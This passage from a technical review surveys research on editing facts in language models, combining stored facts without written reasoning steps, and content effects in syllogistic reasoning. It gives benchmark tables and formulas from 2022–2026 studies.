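| Other facts about the subject stay the same | 0.220 | 0.597 | 0.500 |
| Logical consequences follow: if Maria's brother is now Paul, Paul's sister is Maria | 0.188 | 0.210 | 0.257 |
| The new answer leads on to a further fact: which region is France's capital in? | 0.256 | 0.482 | 0.497 |
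| Another fact leads to the edited one: what is the capital of the country where the Louvre stands? | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The newer methods handle other names perfectly but still miss most of an edit's logical consequences. The zeros in the last row are harder to interpret because there may have been few questions of this type, and a model that can't combine two stored facts would fail them even without an edit.

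*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports a method that scores 9.4% higher than the strongest earlier method on chains of two to four facts. But the researchers gave every method the other facts that had to change along each chain. Identifying those facts is much of the problem, and a knowledge graph with inference rules does it automatically.

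Editing one fact in a model can also change others, which is the kind of error that connectionists expect. After GPT-2 XL was edited to make medicine Pierre Curie's field, it wrote that Curie was known for inventing the first vaccine. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) distinguishes unintended changes to other facts about the same subject from changes to facts about other subjects that happen to have similar internal representations. It uses the similarity between two facts' vectors to predict whether editing one will disturb the other.

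### Hundreds of edits

A database's thousandth update works like its first, but changes to shared weights accumulate. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, compared the main methods under more realistic conditions than earlier studies. They made edits one after another and judged the models' full written answers instead of comparing the probabilities of two candidates. For comparison they included SCR, which leaves the weights alone, stores new facts as text and puts the relevant ones in the prompt. These are the results for a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, a version of Llama trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1:

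| | New answer (%) | New answer, question reworded (%) | Unrelated questions (%) | Consequences of the edit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 3.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.4 |
| ROME | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 46.0 | 35.0 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| SCR | 90.0 | 90.0 | 15.5 | 45.3 |

ROME left the model almost unusable. AlphaEdit got the model to give nearly half of the new answers but roughly halved its score on unrelated questions, and the edited model scored only about 3 points higher than the unedited one on questions about the consequences of the new facts. On Llama 3.1 8B, AlphaEdit scored 69.5% on new answers and 8.6% on consequences. Ren and colleagues also found that an edited reasoning model might begin with the new answer and then return to the old one in its reasoning, or invent an explanation to connect the two. This is what one would expect if the old fact is still in the model.

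Ren and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for the damage. A layer's vectors vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. If an edit shifts the vectors by an amount $c_k$ in direction k, the shift relative to the normal variation in that direction is

$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k},$$

where n is the number of vectors in the sample and $\sigma_k$ measures how much they vary in that direction. In layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, σ ranges from 302.6 down to 0.00000755. The same shift is therefore about 40 million times larger, relative to normal variation, in the weakest direction than in the strongest. Repeated edits add to these distortions.

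The formula alone doesn't show that the edits cause the damage this way, because a large relative change in a direction the model doesn't use would do no harm. The measurements partly support the explanation, since greater distortion accompanied worse results for ROME and MEMIT, but not consistently for AlphaEdit. Ren and colleagues call their account a hypothesis that further tests could refute.

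Standard editing scores can miss the damage edits do to a model. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) made 1,000 edits with five combinations of model and method. In three of them, accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell to between 21% and 28%, where guessing gives 25%. One of the three used a Qwen model with AlphaEdit, which Ren and colleagues had found the most resilient of the methods that change weights. The measured success rate of the edits stayed at 100% throughout.

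How many edits it takes before performance drops depends on the method and the material. In the medical tests of *Beyond Memorization* (2025), models edited with small adapters scored close to zero after 50–100 edits, while AlphaEdit still had moderate accuracy at 100. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that every method it tested on models that handle both images and text had declined sharply by 50 edits. Models edited by directly retraining weights did much better on recent edits than on early ones, so later edits were erasing earlier ones. Some other methods looked stable only because they left unrelated answers unchanged, while their edits increasingly failed.

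Editing methods have become better at preserving the rest of the model. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) multiplies the weights by a matrix that preserves lengths and angles, instead of adding a correction to them. Models with 7–8 billion parameters largely kept their general abilities after long sequences of these edits. With older methods, those abilities fluctuated and tended to decline.

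## Can stored facts be combined without writing out the steps?

Answering "What is the capital of the country where Angkor Wat stands?" requires two facts, that Angkor Wat is in Cambodia and that Cambodia's capital is Phnom Penh. This is a two-hop question, and Cambodia, which the question never mentions, is its bridge entity. A program can answer it from a knowledge graph by following one link and then another, using the same operation both times. A language model can do much the same if it writes a chain of thought. Otherwise it has to combine the two facts inside its layers before it produces the first word of the answer, which is called latent reasoning.

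### One question through the layers

On the standard account of recall, when a model processes the prompt "The capital of the country where Angkor Wat stands is", MLP layers add Cambodia to Angkor Wat's vector as an attribute. Later layers must then treat Cambodia as a new subject and find its capital.

Two simplified grids of weights show what this requires. The first, in an earlier layer, stores the locations of monuments, and the second, in a later layer, stores capitals. Leaving out interference from other facts, the two lookups are

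$$W_1 k_{\text{Angkor Wat}} = v_{\text{Cambodia}}, \qquad W_2\, v_{\text{Cambodia}} = (k_{\text{Cambodia}}\cdot v_{\text{Cambodia}})\; v_{\text{Phnom Penh}}.$$

Here $k_{\text{Cambodia}}$ is the key that the second grid learned from texts containing the word "Cambodia". The vector from the first lookup has to match this key. If their dot product is 1, Phnom Penh comes back at full strength, but if it is 0.1, other facts can easily outweigh it. A vector that makes the model output "Cambodia" doesn't necessarily match the key well.

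The order of the layers matters too. Each layer runs once, so if the model stores Cambodia's capital only in layer 8 but doesn't work out the bridge until layer 15, it can no longer look up the capital. Researchers have improved answers to multi-hop questions by copying vectors from later layers back into earlier ones, as Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Layer-Order Inversion*. A graph has neither problem, because the node where one link ends is the node where the next begins.

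### The gap and the curse

In 2022 Ofir Press and colleagues introduced the term "compositionality gap" for the share of multi-hop questions that a model gets wrong even though it can answer each of the single-fact questions involved. Liu and colleagues tested two older open models on MQuAKE, a set of questions that join two to four facts. Their counts give these gaps:

| | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
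|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 56% | 73% | 81% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41% | 59% | 59% |

Not every correct answer shows that the model combined the facts. Asked for the capital of the country where the Louvre stands, a model could answer "Paris" because "Louvre" and "Paris" so often occur together. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. The best models still combined the facts 80% of the time when the bridge between them was a country, as in this example, but only 5% of the time when it was a year. Models can therefore combine facts from pretraining without writing out the steps, but their success depends heavily on the kind of bridge.

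Invented facts rule out such shortcuts completely. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B Instruct and GPT-4o on facts about fictional people and then asked two-hop questions. The models could answer with a chain of thought, but without one they failed completely if they had learned the two facts separately. The researchers called this the "two-hop curse". The revised paper, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), has a less sweeping title and shows how much depends on where the facts come from:

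| Source of the two facts | Can models join them without written steps? |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, in separate documents | No |
| Fine-tuning, in the same document | Yes |
| The prompt | Yes |
| One from pretraining, one from fine-tuning | Yes, at least sometimes |

Discussions of the curse often fail to distinguish these settings. A model's failure to combine two newly taught facts is weak evidence about whether it can combine facts that appeared in thousands of its pretraining texts. The revised paper also reports that two attempted repairs did not help. One forced the model to store the facts in the right order across its layers, and the other encouraged it to work out the bridge.

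### Answers that appear before the bridge

If models work through a question one hop at a time, the bridge should become readable in an earlier layer than the answer. Liu and colleagues tested this by copying a vector from the middle of a multi-hop question into a blank slot in another prompt and reading what the model wrote about it. In Llama 3, on two-hop questions that the model got right, the bridge first became readable at layer 4.6 on average and the answer at layer 10.1, as expected. On four-hop questions the order was reversed, with the final answer readable at the last position by layer 4.2 and the first bridge readable at the subject by layer 5.6.

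They propose that early layers recall many related items at once, including likely answers, and that attention in later layers picks one out. When they disturbed the models' activity in different layers and positions, they found that this early recall contributed to the answers, especially in weaker models and on longer chains.

This is good evidence that models don't always look up facts one after another, but weaker evidence about what happens when a model can't guess the answer. An item can be readable before the model has any basis for choosing it, and an early sign of the final answer could come from the kind of shortcut that the stricter tests remove. The order also isn't always reversed. In GPT-J, the answer to four-hop questions became readable at layer 9.5 on average, well after the first bridge at layer 5.4.

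### One copy of a fact may not be enough

Researchers who train a small model from scratch know exactly which facts it has seen and in what form. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer on made-up triples. It saw every fact on its own. It also saw two-hop questions, but only about some of the facts, which we can call the practised ones. The test questions combined practised and unpractised facts in all four ways:

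| Fact needed first | Fact needed second | Result on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Perfect after long training |
| Unpractised | Practised | Improved later in training |
| Practised | Unpractised | Near chance |
| Unpractised | Unpractised | Near chance |

The model could answer a single question about any of these facts, but it failed whenever it had to use an unpractised one in the second step.

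The bridge entity was readable by layer 5, and late in training, replacing its vector with one for the same entity from a different fact still gave the right answer. The failure occurred in the layers above. For a single fact, the lower layers had already found the answer by layer 5, and a linear transformation described the rest of the route to the output almost perfectly. The upper layers had only learned to turn an answer into a word. A two-hop question required them to look up a fact about the bridge entity, which training had not taught them to do for unpractised facts.

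When Zhang and colleagues trained the upper layers on the unpractised facts in the form of internal vectors, the model did much better on the questions it had failed. So an ordinary transformer seems to need a fact stored twice, in the lower layers for direct questions and in the upper layers for use as a second step, whereas a knowledge graph needs it stored only once.

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found a similar limit in ordinary sentences. They invented 100,000 people, each with a friend, an enemy, and attributes such as a birthday and a university. Small GPT-2 models learned to answer about 97% of single-fact questions but only about 1% of questions such as "When was Zinedine's closest friend born?" Increasing model size from 124 million to 774 million parameters made no difference.

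The researchers then added two-hop statements to the pretraining text for some of the people and kept the rest as a held-out group. After fine-tuning on questions about three quarters of the people in the added text, they tested the model on the remaining quarter and on the held-out group:

| Two-hop statements added to pretraining | People in the added text | Held-out people |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences that name the friend | 2% | 2% |
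| Sentences that don't name the friend | 54% | 1% |
| Triples that don't name the friend | 71% | 1% |
| Sentences and triples, with and without the name | 76% | 1% |

Naming the friend probably doesn't help because the model can then predict the birthday from the name, which takes only one fact. Even the 76% may not come from joining facts. If the text says when Zinedine's friend was born, the model can memorise the date as one more fact about Zinedine. The same models scored 1% on three-hop questions, which fits this explanation.

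The held-out column is close to the test that the critics' argument requires, since the rule stays the same and only the names change, and the models fail it. Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model can't join facts about people who never appeared in such a context in its training text, whatever the format of the added text. But their evidence comes from small models, artificial biographies and two relations, and real pretraining text mentions most well-known people and places in many different contexts.

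### Running the same layers again

If models fail because their upper layers lack the facts stored in the lower layers, one remedy is to use the lower layers twice. A looped transformer does this by passing its vectors through the same layers again, so a fact stored once is available for both steps. When Zhang and colleagues replaced their model's eight separate layers with two passes through four layers, it succeeded on all four kinds of question.

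Looping a transformer doesn't always enable it to combine stored facts. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, built two separate made-up worlds with 500 entities and 5,000 facts each. Their models saw the facts of both worlds but two-hop sentences about only one. On two-hop questions about the other world, neither a standard transformer nor a plain looped one scored above 1.2%. Zhang and Chen attribute the looped model's failure to the bridge reaching the second pass as an internal vector instead of as the word's own embedding. They limit this explanation to training data like theirs, with only a few two-hop sentences for each fact, because a looped model can succeed when it sees many more.

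Their own looped design, Baton, adds a step between the passes. It converts the model's prediction for the bridge back into that word's embedding and feeds it to the second pass, which therefore receives the bridge in the same form as if someone had typed it. The best two of three versions answered 98–100% of the questions about the other world.

That result came from training the model to predict only the answers. When the model was trained to predict every token, as language models normally are, one of the two versions failed completely. The other reached an average peak of 78% but then got worse, and its six runs ended between 14% and 86%. During the decline, the model could still recall both facts separately but lost the ability to take the second step. Zhang and Chen traced part of the problem to chance patterns in the training sentences. Removing these raised the average peak to 93%,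 but performance still declined afterwards. Even an architecture that can combine facts reliably may therefore lose that ability as ordinary training continues.

### Facts that a model can say but not use

Fine-tuning seems to add another problem. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) argues that the model's reasoning works but fine-tuning stores new facts in the wrong form. In Shi's example, a model learns that Lena Hart is now a citizen of Japan. It answers "Japan" when asked for her country, but when asked for that country's head of state, it names the one from her old country. Many researchers concluded that the model had not learned to reason with the new fact, and tried to supply practice in reasoning.

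To find out which layers of a model use the bridge entity, Shi took the vector for an entity from a neutral sentence, "This is about Japan", and inserted it at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart". In Qwen2.5-7B, inserting the right entity's vector at any layer from 2 to 10 raised accuracy on the second step from 3–6% to 20–26%, not far below the 22–34% reached when the question named the entity. Inserting it in late layers didn't work.

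Fine-tuning hardly changes the bridge at the point where the second step uses it. At layer 24 of 28, the last layer at which Qwen2.5-7B still depends on the bridge, the vector at the end of the phrase was closer to the new country than to the old one in 23% of questions before the edit and only 38% after. The model had learned to output "Japan", but the second step still largely used the old country. Wang and Sun traced the reversal curse partly to a similar split between processing a name as input and producing it as output.

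Shi's remedy, LEGIBLE, adds a term to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} = \frac{\lVert h_t(d(s)) - e_t(o)\rVert^2}{\lVert e_t(o)\rVert^2}.$$

Here d(s) is a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart", and $h_t(d(s))$ is the vector at its last token in layer t. The target, $e_t(o)$, is the unedited model's vector for "Japan" in the neutral sentence at the same layer. Minimising the loss makes the phrase's vector more like the one for "Japan", so the layers that use it get similar input from both. Another term keeps the vectors for a few other people's countries where they were. Training doesn't include any two-hop questions.

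Shi tested the method on 213 questions whose bridge had changed and whose answer was a fact the model already knew:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original facts, before editing | 54% | 51% | 52% |
| New fact, ordinary fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| New fact, with practice in reasoning (CaKE) | 27% | 34% | 31% |
| New fact, LEGIBLE | 71% | 62% | 63% |

The models combined the new facts more often than facts learned in pretraining. In the most direct test of the explanation, Shi took a model after ordinary fine-tuning and changed only the bridge vector. Inserting the new entity's vector roughly doubled Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy, to about 55%. On a version of the benchmark that gave the two-hop curse its name, LEGIBLE raised Llama 3's score from 17% to 49%. The score was 67% when the bridge was named outright.

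This explains much of why so few consequences follow from an edit, but the repair is incomplete. After an edit, the models still gave correct answers for only 46–66% of the facts they had previously got right about other subjects of the same relation, though ordinary fine-tuning preserved even fewer. The scoring was also lenient. When Shi rejected any answer that also mentioned the bridge or the old answer, LEGIBLE's scores fell to 45–53%, still above the 30–37% for the original facts. In every test, the bridge was something the model had already learned, such as Japan. LEGIBLE has not been tested on cases where both facts are new, which is where the original curse was worst.

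### When both facts are in the prompt

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu's Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* puts the facts in the prompt instead of the weights, so the way weights store facts cannot explain a failure. The prompt gives three people's birth years, in sentences such as "Ann was born in 1987". It then matches three more people to the first three by birth year, as in "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", and the model must complete a sentence with Bob's year. The problem is seven short sentences long, and guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time.

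Allen-Zhu trained 64 models with 1.3 billion to 8 billion parameters, almost all on a trillion tokens of text. They included standard transformers and models that replace attention with a running summary of the text. With no unrelated text between the sentences, every model scored within 5 points of guessing except the transformers with 8 billion parameters, which reached about 50%. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text between the sentences removed most of that advantage.

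The same models were right at least 99% of the time when a sentence stated the year directly. For a transformer, the prompt is close to an explicit memory, because each fact has its own sentence and attention can find the relevant one. The models still couldn't use what they found in one sentence to search for another, so poor storage can't fully explain two-hop failures. A model also has to learn to use the result of one lookup to start the next, and models seem to learn this slowly from ordinary text.

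These were base models, tested before any further training to follow instructions or reason, so the result doesn't set a limit for transformers. Balesni and colleagues' models could combine facts given in the prompt. Allen-Zhu thinks larger models may well learn the skill, and recommends including simple reasoning examples early in pretraining instead of saving them for later stages.

### Two to five hops in frontier models

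The largest models do much better. In January 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tested commercial models on questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The facts in each question had little to do with each other, which makes shortcuts unlikely, and always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. The models had to answer immediately:

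| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions. Gemini has no setting that turns its reasoning off, so Greenblatt used a workaround and estimated a little under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning had substantially inflated Gemini's scores.

The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini come from prompts that ended with the numbers from 1 to 300. This filler contains no information about the question, but without it Gemini's scores fell to 46% and 18%. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that filler helps on several tasks, up to a point, whereas an earlier study found no benefit in commercial models. Each extra token gives the model another position at which to run its layers but adds no layers, so filler probably helps the model search for facts in parallel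 more than it helps it follow a longer chain of steps.

In another of Greenblatt's experiments, models had to add two numbers from memory, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death. Claude Opus 4.5 was right 85.7% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 89.0%. When they had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum of two such numbers, Claude scored 7.3% and Gemini 36.0%. The models could usually recall two facts and add them, but had much more trouble using the sum to look up a third.

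The contrast with small models is even greater when the facts are in the prompt. Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 a table of every possible answer for each hop. When the prompt repeated the problem and the tables, the model combined two or three facts perfectly and four facts more than 75% of the time.

By September 2026 the range had grown. Rohan Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without...* (2026), compared two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 questions, most of them newly made up. Several ask for the element whose atomic number is the number of letters in the surname of the inventor after whom a certain airport is named. They differ in how far back the chain begins:

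| The question identifies the airport by | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, the city it serves | 100% | 30% |
| The last national capital down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The last national capital down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but with "the birth city of Albert Einstein" for Ulm | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates that Astra can follow at most four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol two or three. The study is small and informal, and a model may sometimes skip a step. But performance falls steadily as the chain gets longer, as we would expect if Astra does most of the steps, because a memorised answer wouldn't depend on where the question began.

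Looping may explain part of Astra's success. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes press reports that Astra reuses its layers, and OpenAI's reply that the company had limited this reuse. Subramani suggests that looping gives a model several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers, which is how it helped the small models. The comparison with Sol can't confirm that looping helped Astra, because the two models surely differ in other ways. Raschka's *OpenAI Astra looped transformers* points out that a larger ordinary model would also do more of its computation without writing it down. According to *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, depth alone is unlikely to explain the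 difference between GPT-4's near-failure on three hops and Astra's success on longer chains.

### What a written step changes

Opus 4.5 scored below 31% on Greenblatt's two-hop questions when it had to answer immediately. When it could reason first, it scored above 95% at every number of hops. It had the facts stored, since it answered 99.7% of the single-fact questions correctly.

Suppose that a model answering the question about Angkor Wat first writes "Angkor Wat is in Cambodia". The word "Cambodia" is now part of the text, so its embedding enters at the first layer and passes through all the others. The model can then retrieve Cambodia's capital whether that fact is stored in layer 8 or layer 20. The word is also in the same form as in the texts from which the model learned the capital. Only that one fact is still needed to answer the question. Baton's extra step between passes does the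 same thing inside the model, without writing the word out.

This also explains why the two-hop curse disappears when a model writes out its steps. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model can say that Lena Hart is a citizen of Japan, but "Japan" isn't represented where the layers that look up heads of state can use it. Writing "Japan" makes it available to those layers. Allen-Zhu describes the general effect as turning reasoning over stored knowledge into reasoning over the text in the prompt, which is easier.

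However, a written word carries less information than a vector. While the bridge is still a vector, it can represent both Cambodia and Thailand as possibilities, and later layers can compare them with the rest of the question. Writing "Thailand" commits the model to the wrong country, and every later step will start from there unless the model corrects the mistake.

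## Do models follow the form of an argument or its content?

A system that follows the form of an argument should reason as well about made-up things, such as "muffelets", as about dogs. It should also handle new combinations of familiar parts and be just as accurate when the conclusion is absurd. Tests of this ability usually put all the necessary information in the prompt, so poor recall can't explain a failure.

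### New combinations of known words

In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published SCAN, an invented language of about 20,000 commands that translate into actions by fixed rules, so that "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. Recurrent networks trained on a random 80% of the commands translated more than 99% of the rest correctly. Lake and Baroni then changed the training set so that "jump" appeared only as a command on its own. The networks still learned to translate "jump", "walk twice" and "run twice", but even the best one translated only about 1% of commands like "jump twice" correctly. When "turn left" was restricted in the same way, the score was about 90%, probably because the action for turning left also occurs in the translations of other commands. The networks therefore depended on which combinations they had seen, as Fodor and Pylyshyn would have predicted.

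In 2023 the same two researchers used meta-learning to largely remove the problem. They trained a small transformer on thousands of tasks, each with its own grammar and word meanings, so memorising word meanings didn't help. Given a few examples of a new grammar, people followed it about 80% of the time, and the network did about as well. When trained this way on SCAN, the network got fewer than 1% of the "jump" commands wrong, but it still failed when the answer had to be longer than any in its training data.

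The network was an ordinary transformer, so the improvement came from the training tasks. This agrees with Li and Webb's finding that varied training data leads small models to develop variables. Critics can reply that the researchers used symbolic grammars to write the tasks. Large pretrained models needed less help. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google gave one of OpenAI's models 14 examples of how to split a SCAN command into shorter commands and build up the answer. The model then solved at least 99% of the test with long outputs, compared with 16% when it used an ordinary chain of thought.

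It is less clear whether models also build up the meaning of natural phrases part by part. In *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?*, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026) replaced the vectors for the pieces of each word with their average, and checked whether models could still name a word from its definition. When they did this near the first layer of Llama 3 8B, the model lost 25% of the answers it had previously got right. It lost 6% when they did it a quarter of the way through, and 3% three quarters of the way through. For Gemma 2B, the losses were 24%, 16% and 31%. Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that models spread composition over many layers instead of completing it at one. But averaging also loses the order of the pieces, so this test would damage even a model that combined them perfectly in later layers.

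### Multiplication as a graph of steps

To multiply 24 by 37, one can work out 24 × 7 = 168 and 24 × 3 = 72, shift the 72 to make 720, and add 168 to get 888. These steps form a graph in which each node is an intermediate result, with links from the numbers it depends on. Larger numbers need a larger graph but the same kinds of step. Someone who knows the procedure should therefore be able to multiply numbers of any length, apart from the occasional slip.

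Nouha Dziri and colleagues used such graphs to test language models in *Faith and Fate* (2023). Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* reports that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, but two four-digit numbers only 4% of the time. Occasional slips can't explain a drop this large. Multiplying two three-digit numbers requires nine single-digit products, and multiplying two four-digit numbers requires 16. If each product had the same chance of being right in both cases, 59% on the smaller problems would imply about 39% on the larger ones.

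Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on 1.8 million multiplications. The model did very well on new problems of the sizes it was trained on, which included three digits by three and two digits by four, but it was right only 2% of the time on four digits by three. The researchers concluded that models match parts of a problem to similar parts in their training data instead of learning the procedure.

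Some of this failure comes from how models represent numbers. To add or multiply, a model has to keep track of each digit's place, which is a binding problem. Tom Goldstein and colleagues gave each digit extra information about its position and trained a transformer to add numbers of up to 20 digits. It then added 100-digit numbers with 98% accuracy, compared with about 3% for a model without this information. The result covers only addition, but it shows that a network can fail to extend a rule mainly because it loses track of positions, rather than because it can't learn rules.

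In *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms* (2024), Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues asked whether a model learns a procedure more easily if it already knows the parts. One of their tasks uses a list of short words, in which a word's last two characters point to another word that starts with the same two. The model has to follow this chain but write down only the right-hand neighbour of each word in it. To write each word, it must step left from the last neighbour it wrote to get back to the chain, follow the pointer, and step right again.

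A transformer with 150 million parameters was trained from scratch on this task and on simpler tasks that each practised some of its steps, such as copying a list backwards. It learned all the simpler tasks perfectly, but needed a million examples to learn the combined task, about ten times as many as for all the simpler tasks together. A model trained without the simpler tasks learned the combined task about as quickly, so the practice seems to have helped little. The result was similar for multiplication, with addition and multiplication by a single digit as the simpler tasks.

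Thomm and colleagues also wrote a search program with 121 adjustable settings, which learned the combined task from one example. Its success is limited evidence for symbols, because the researchers supplied the three operations, while the transformer had to discover them. In one of the simpler tasks, the model solved the same problem but wrote down the words in the chain as well as their neighbours, and it learned this far more easily. Training the middle layers to predict the hidden words also helped. A model with 28 million parameters then needed 300,000 examples, a number at which the larger model still scored 0%. So the main difficulty may have been carrying out several steps without writing them down, as with two-hop questions about stored facts.

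These were small models with no other training. Thomm and colleagues also prompted GPT-4 and Gemini to do the tasks, and both were unreliable, though these were the versions available in 2024.

### What one pass can compute

A transformer runs a fixed number of layers for each token, so it can perform only a limited number of sequential operations before producing a token, however long the problem is. In 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal used this limit to show that a single pass with limited numerical precision can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve, including multiplication.

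One problem probably outside this class is following a ball under one of five cups while someone swaps the cups any number of times. Most theorists believe that no circuit of fixed depth can do this for sequences of every length, though no one has proved it. A fixed number of layers could still, in principle, handle long sequences. One layer could combine the swaps in pairs, the next could combine those results in pairs, and so on, so twenty layers would cover about a million swaps.

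Binghui Peng, Christos Papadimitriou and colleagues found a more concrete limit by calculating how much information attention can carry. Suppose a prompt lists the father of every person in a town, then every father's birth date, and asks when Frédéric's father was born. In a one-layer model, the last position can use attention to look up Frédéric but not Nicolas, because Nicolas has not yet been identified as the father.

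The sentences about birth dates must therefore pass on enough information to answer a question about any father. But attention returns only a weighted average. In each head, these sentences together contribute at most d numbers to the average and one more for their total weight. With H heads and p bits per number, that makes H(d + 1)p bits. A list that gives each of n people one of n possible dates contains n log₂ n bits, so the layer must get some questions wrong whenever

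$$H(d+1)\,p < n\log_2 n.$$

With 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the left side is 66,048. The proof therefore applies to lists of more than about 5,300 people.

A second layer removes this obstacle, since the first layer can find Nicolas and the second can look up the date. In December 2024 Peng and two colleagues proved a version of this limit for deeper models. For any fixed L, a transformer with L layers needs vectors whose size grows as a power of the input length to compose L functions.

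Written steps remove the limit in both arguments. Once the model has written "Nicolas", the next pass can send out a query about Nicolas, and a model that writes down the ball's position after each swap only has to handle one swap at a time. Haotian Ye and colleagues proved that a chain of thought lets a transformer solve problems it can't solve in a single pass. With enough steps, it can in principle solve any problem that an ordinary program can solve in a reasonable time. But as Ye told Quanta Magazine, a trained model won't necessarily do so.

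The same caution applies to the negative results, which concern the best possible weights on large enough problems, whereas real failures usually happen on much smaller ones. Allen-Zhu's models, with up to 8 billion parameters, struggled to match the birth years of people in seven short sentences, far below the 5,300 entries that even one layer might handle. But Claude Opus 4.5 combined two or three facts perfectly without writing out steps when the prompt repeated the question and the tables of possible answers. Both results are consistent with the theorems, so the difference must come from model size and training.

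### Absurd conclusions and irrelevant kiwis

A syllogism draws a conclusion from two premises. It is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are, whatever the words mean. These two, which Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, use as examples, set validity against belief:

- All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore whales walk. (Valid, but hard to believe.)
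- All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers. (Invalid, but easy to believe.)

People often reject valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions and accept invalid arguments with believable ones. Lampinen and colleagues found in 2022 that language models do the same, as connectionists would expect of a system that weighs many associations at once.

Poddar and colleagues gave 14 models 160 syllogisms and asked for a one-word verdict on each. They measured bias as accuracy on syllogisms where logic and belief agree minus accuracy on those where logic and belief conflict. Twelve models were more accurate when the two agreed, and the average gap was 10.8 percentage points. The gap was below 2 points for the best models and as high as 46.9 for the weakest. The best models were therefore close to following form alone.

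The measure is flawed, however, because it counts conclusions about nonsense as unbelievable, when they are neither believable nor unbelievable. Half the syllogisms use nonsense words, as in "All blargs are zimons". By the study's published totals, 38 of the 78 syllogisms in which logic and belief are supposed to conflict are valid ones about nonsense. A model that was just less likely to call nonsense "correct" would therefore look biased. That would still be a failure to follow form, and it is close to the muffelet test, but it isn't the same as accepting conclusions because they are plausible.

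Work on models' vectors gives more direct evidence that plausibility interferes with logic. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reports that models represent "valid" and "plausible" as similar directions. Pushing a vector along the "plausible" direction makes the model more likely to judge an argument valid. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes another study, which found a circuit that suppresses the term shared by the two premises and carries the remaining terms to the conclusion. Additional attention heads that encode beliefs contaminate the circuit's output. So models seem to have a mechanism that follows an argument's form and others that respond to its content.

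Researchers were still working on this problem in 2026, when the annual SemEval competition included a task with 960 syllogisms, split equally among the four combinations of validity and believability. Some teams combined neural and symbolic components, as in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026). *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a simple strategy that substantially reduced the content effect by extracting each argument's abstract structure. These systems work around the bias, so they don't show that language models have overcome it.

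The competition's scores are hard to interpret. The organisers combined accuracy and the content effect, CE, as follows:

$$\text{Score} = \frac{\text{Accuracy}}{1+\ln(1+\text{CE})}.$$

When accuracy and content effect are both measured in percentage points, a system with 95% accuracy and no content effect scores 95. A content effect of one point, which could easily arise by chance, lowers the score to 56. A system with only 60% accuracy on each of the four groups would rank higher.

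In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple ran a similar test with arithmetic word problems. They turned 100 school problems into templates and filled them with new names and numbers. Accuracy varied from one set to the next, and it fell more when the numbers changed than when the names did. Some small models scored several points lower than on the original problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the originals, but GPT-4o lost almost nothing.

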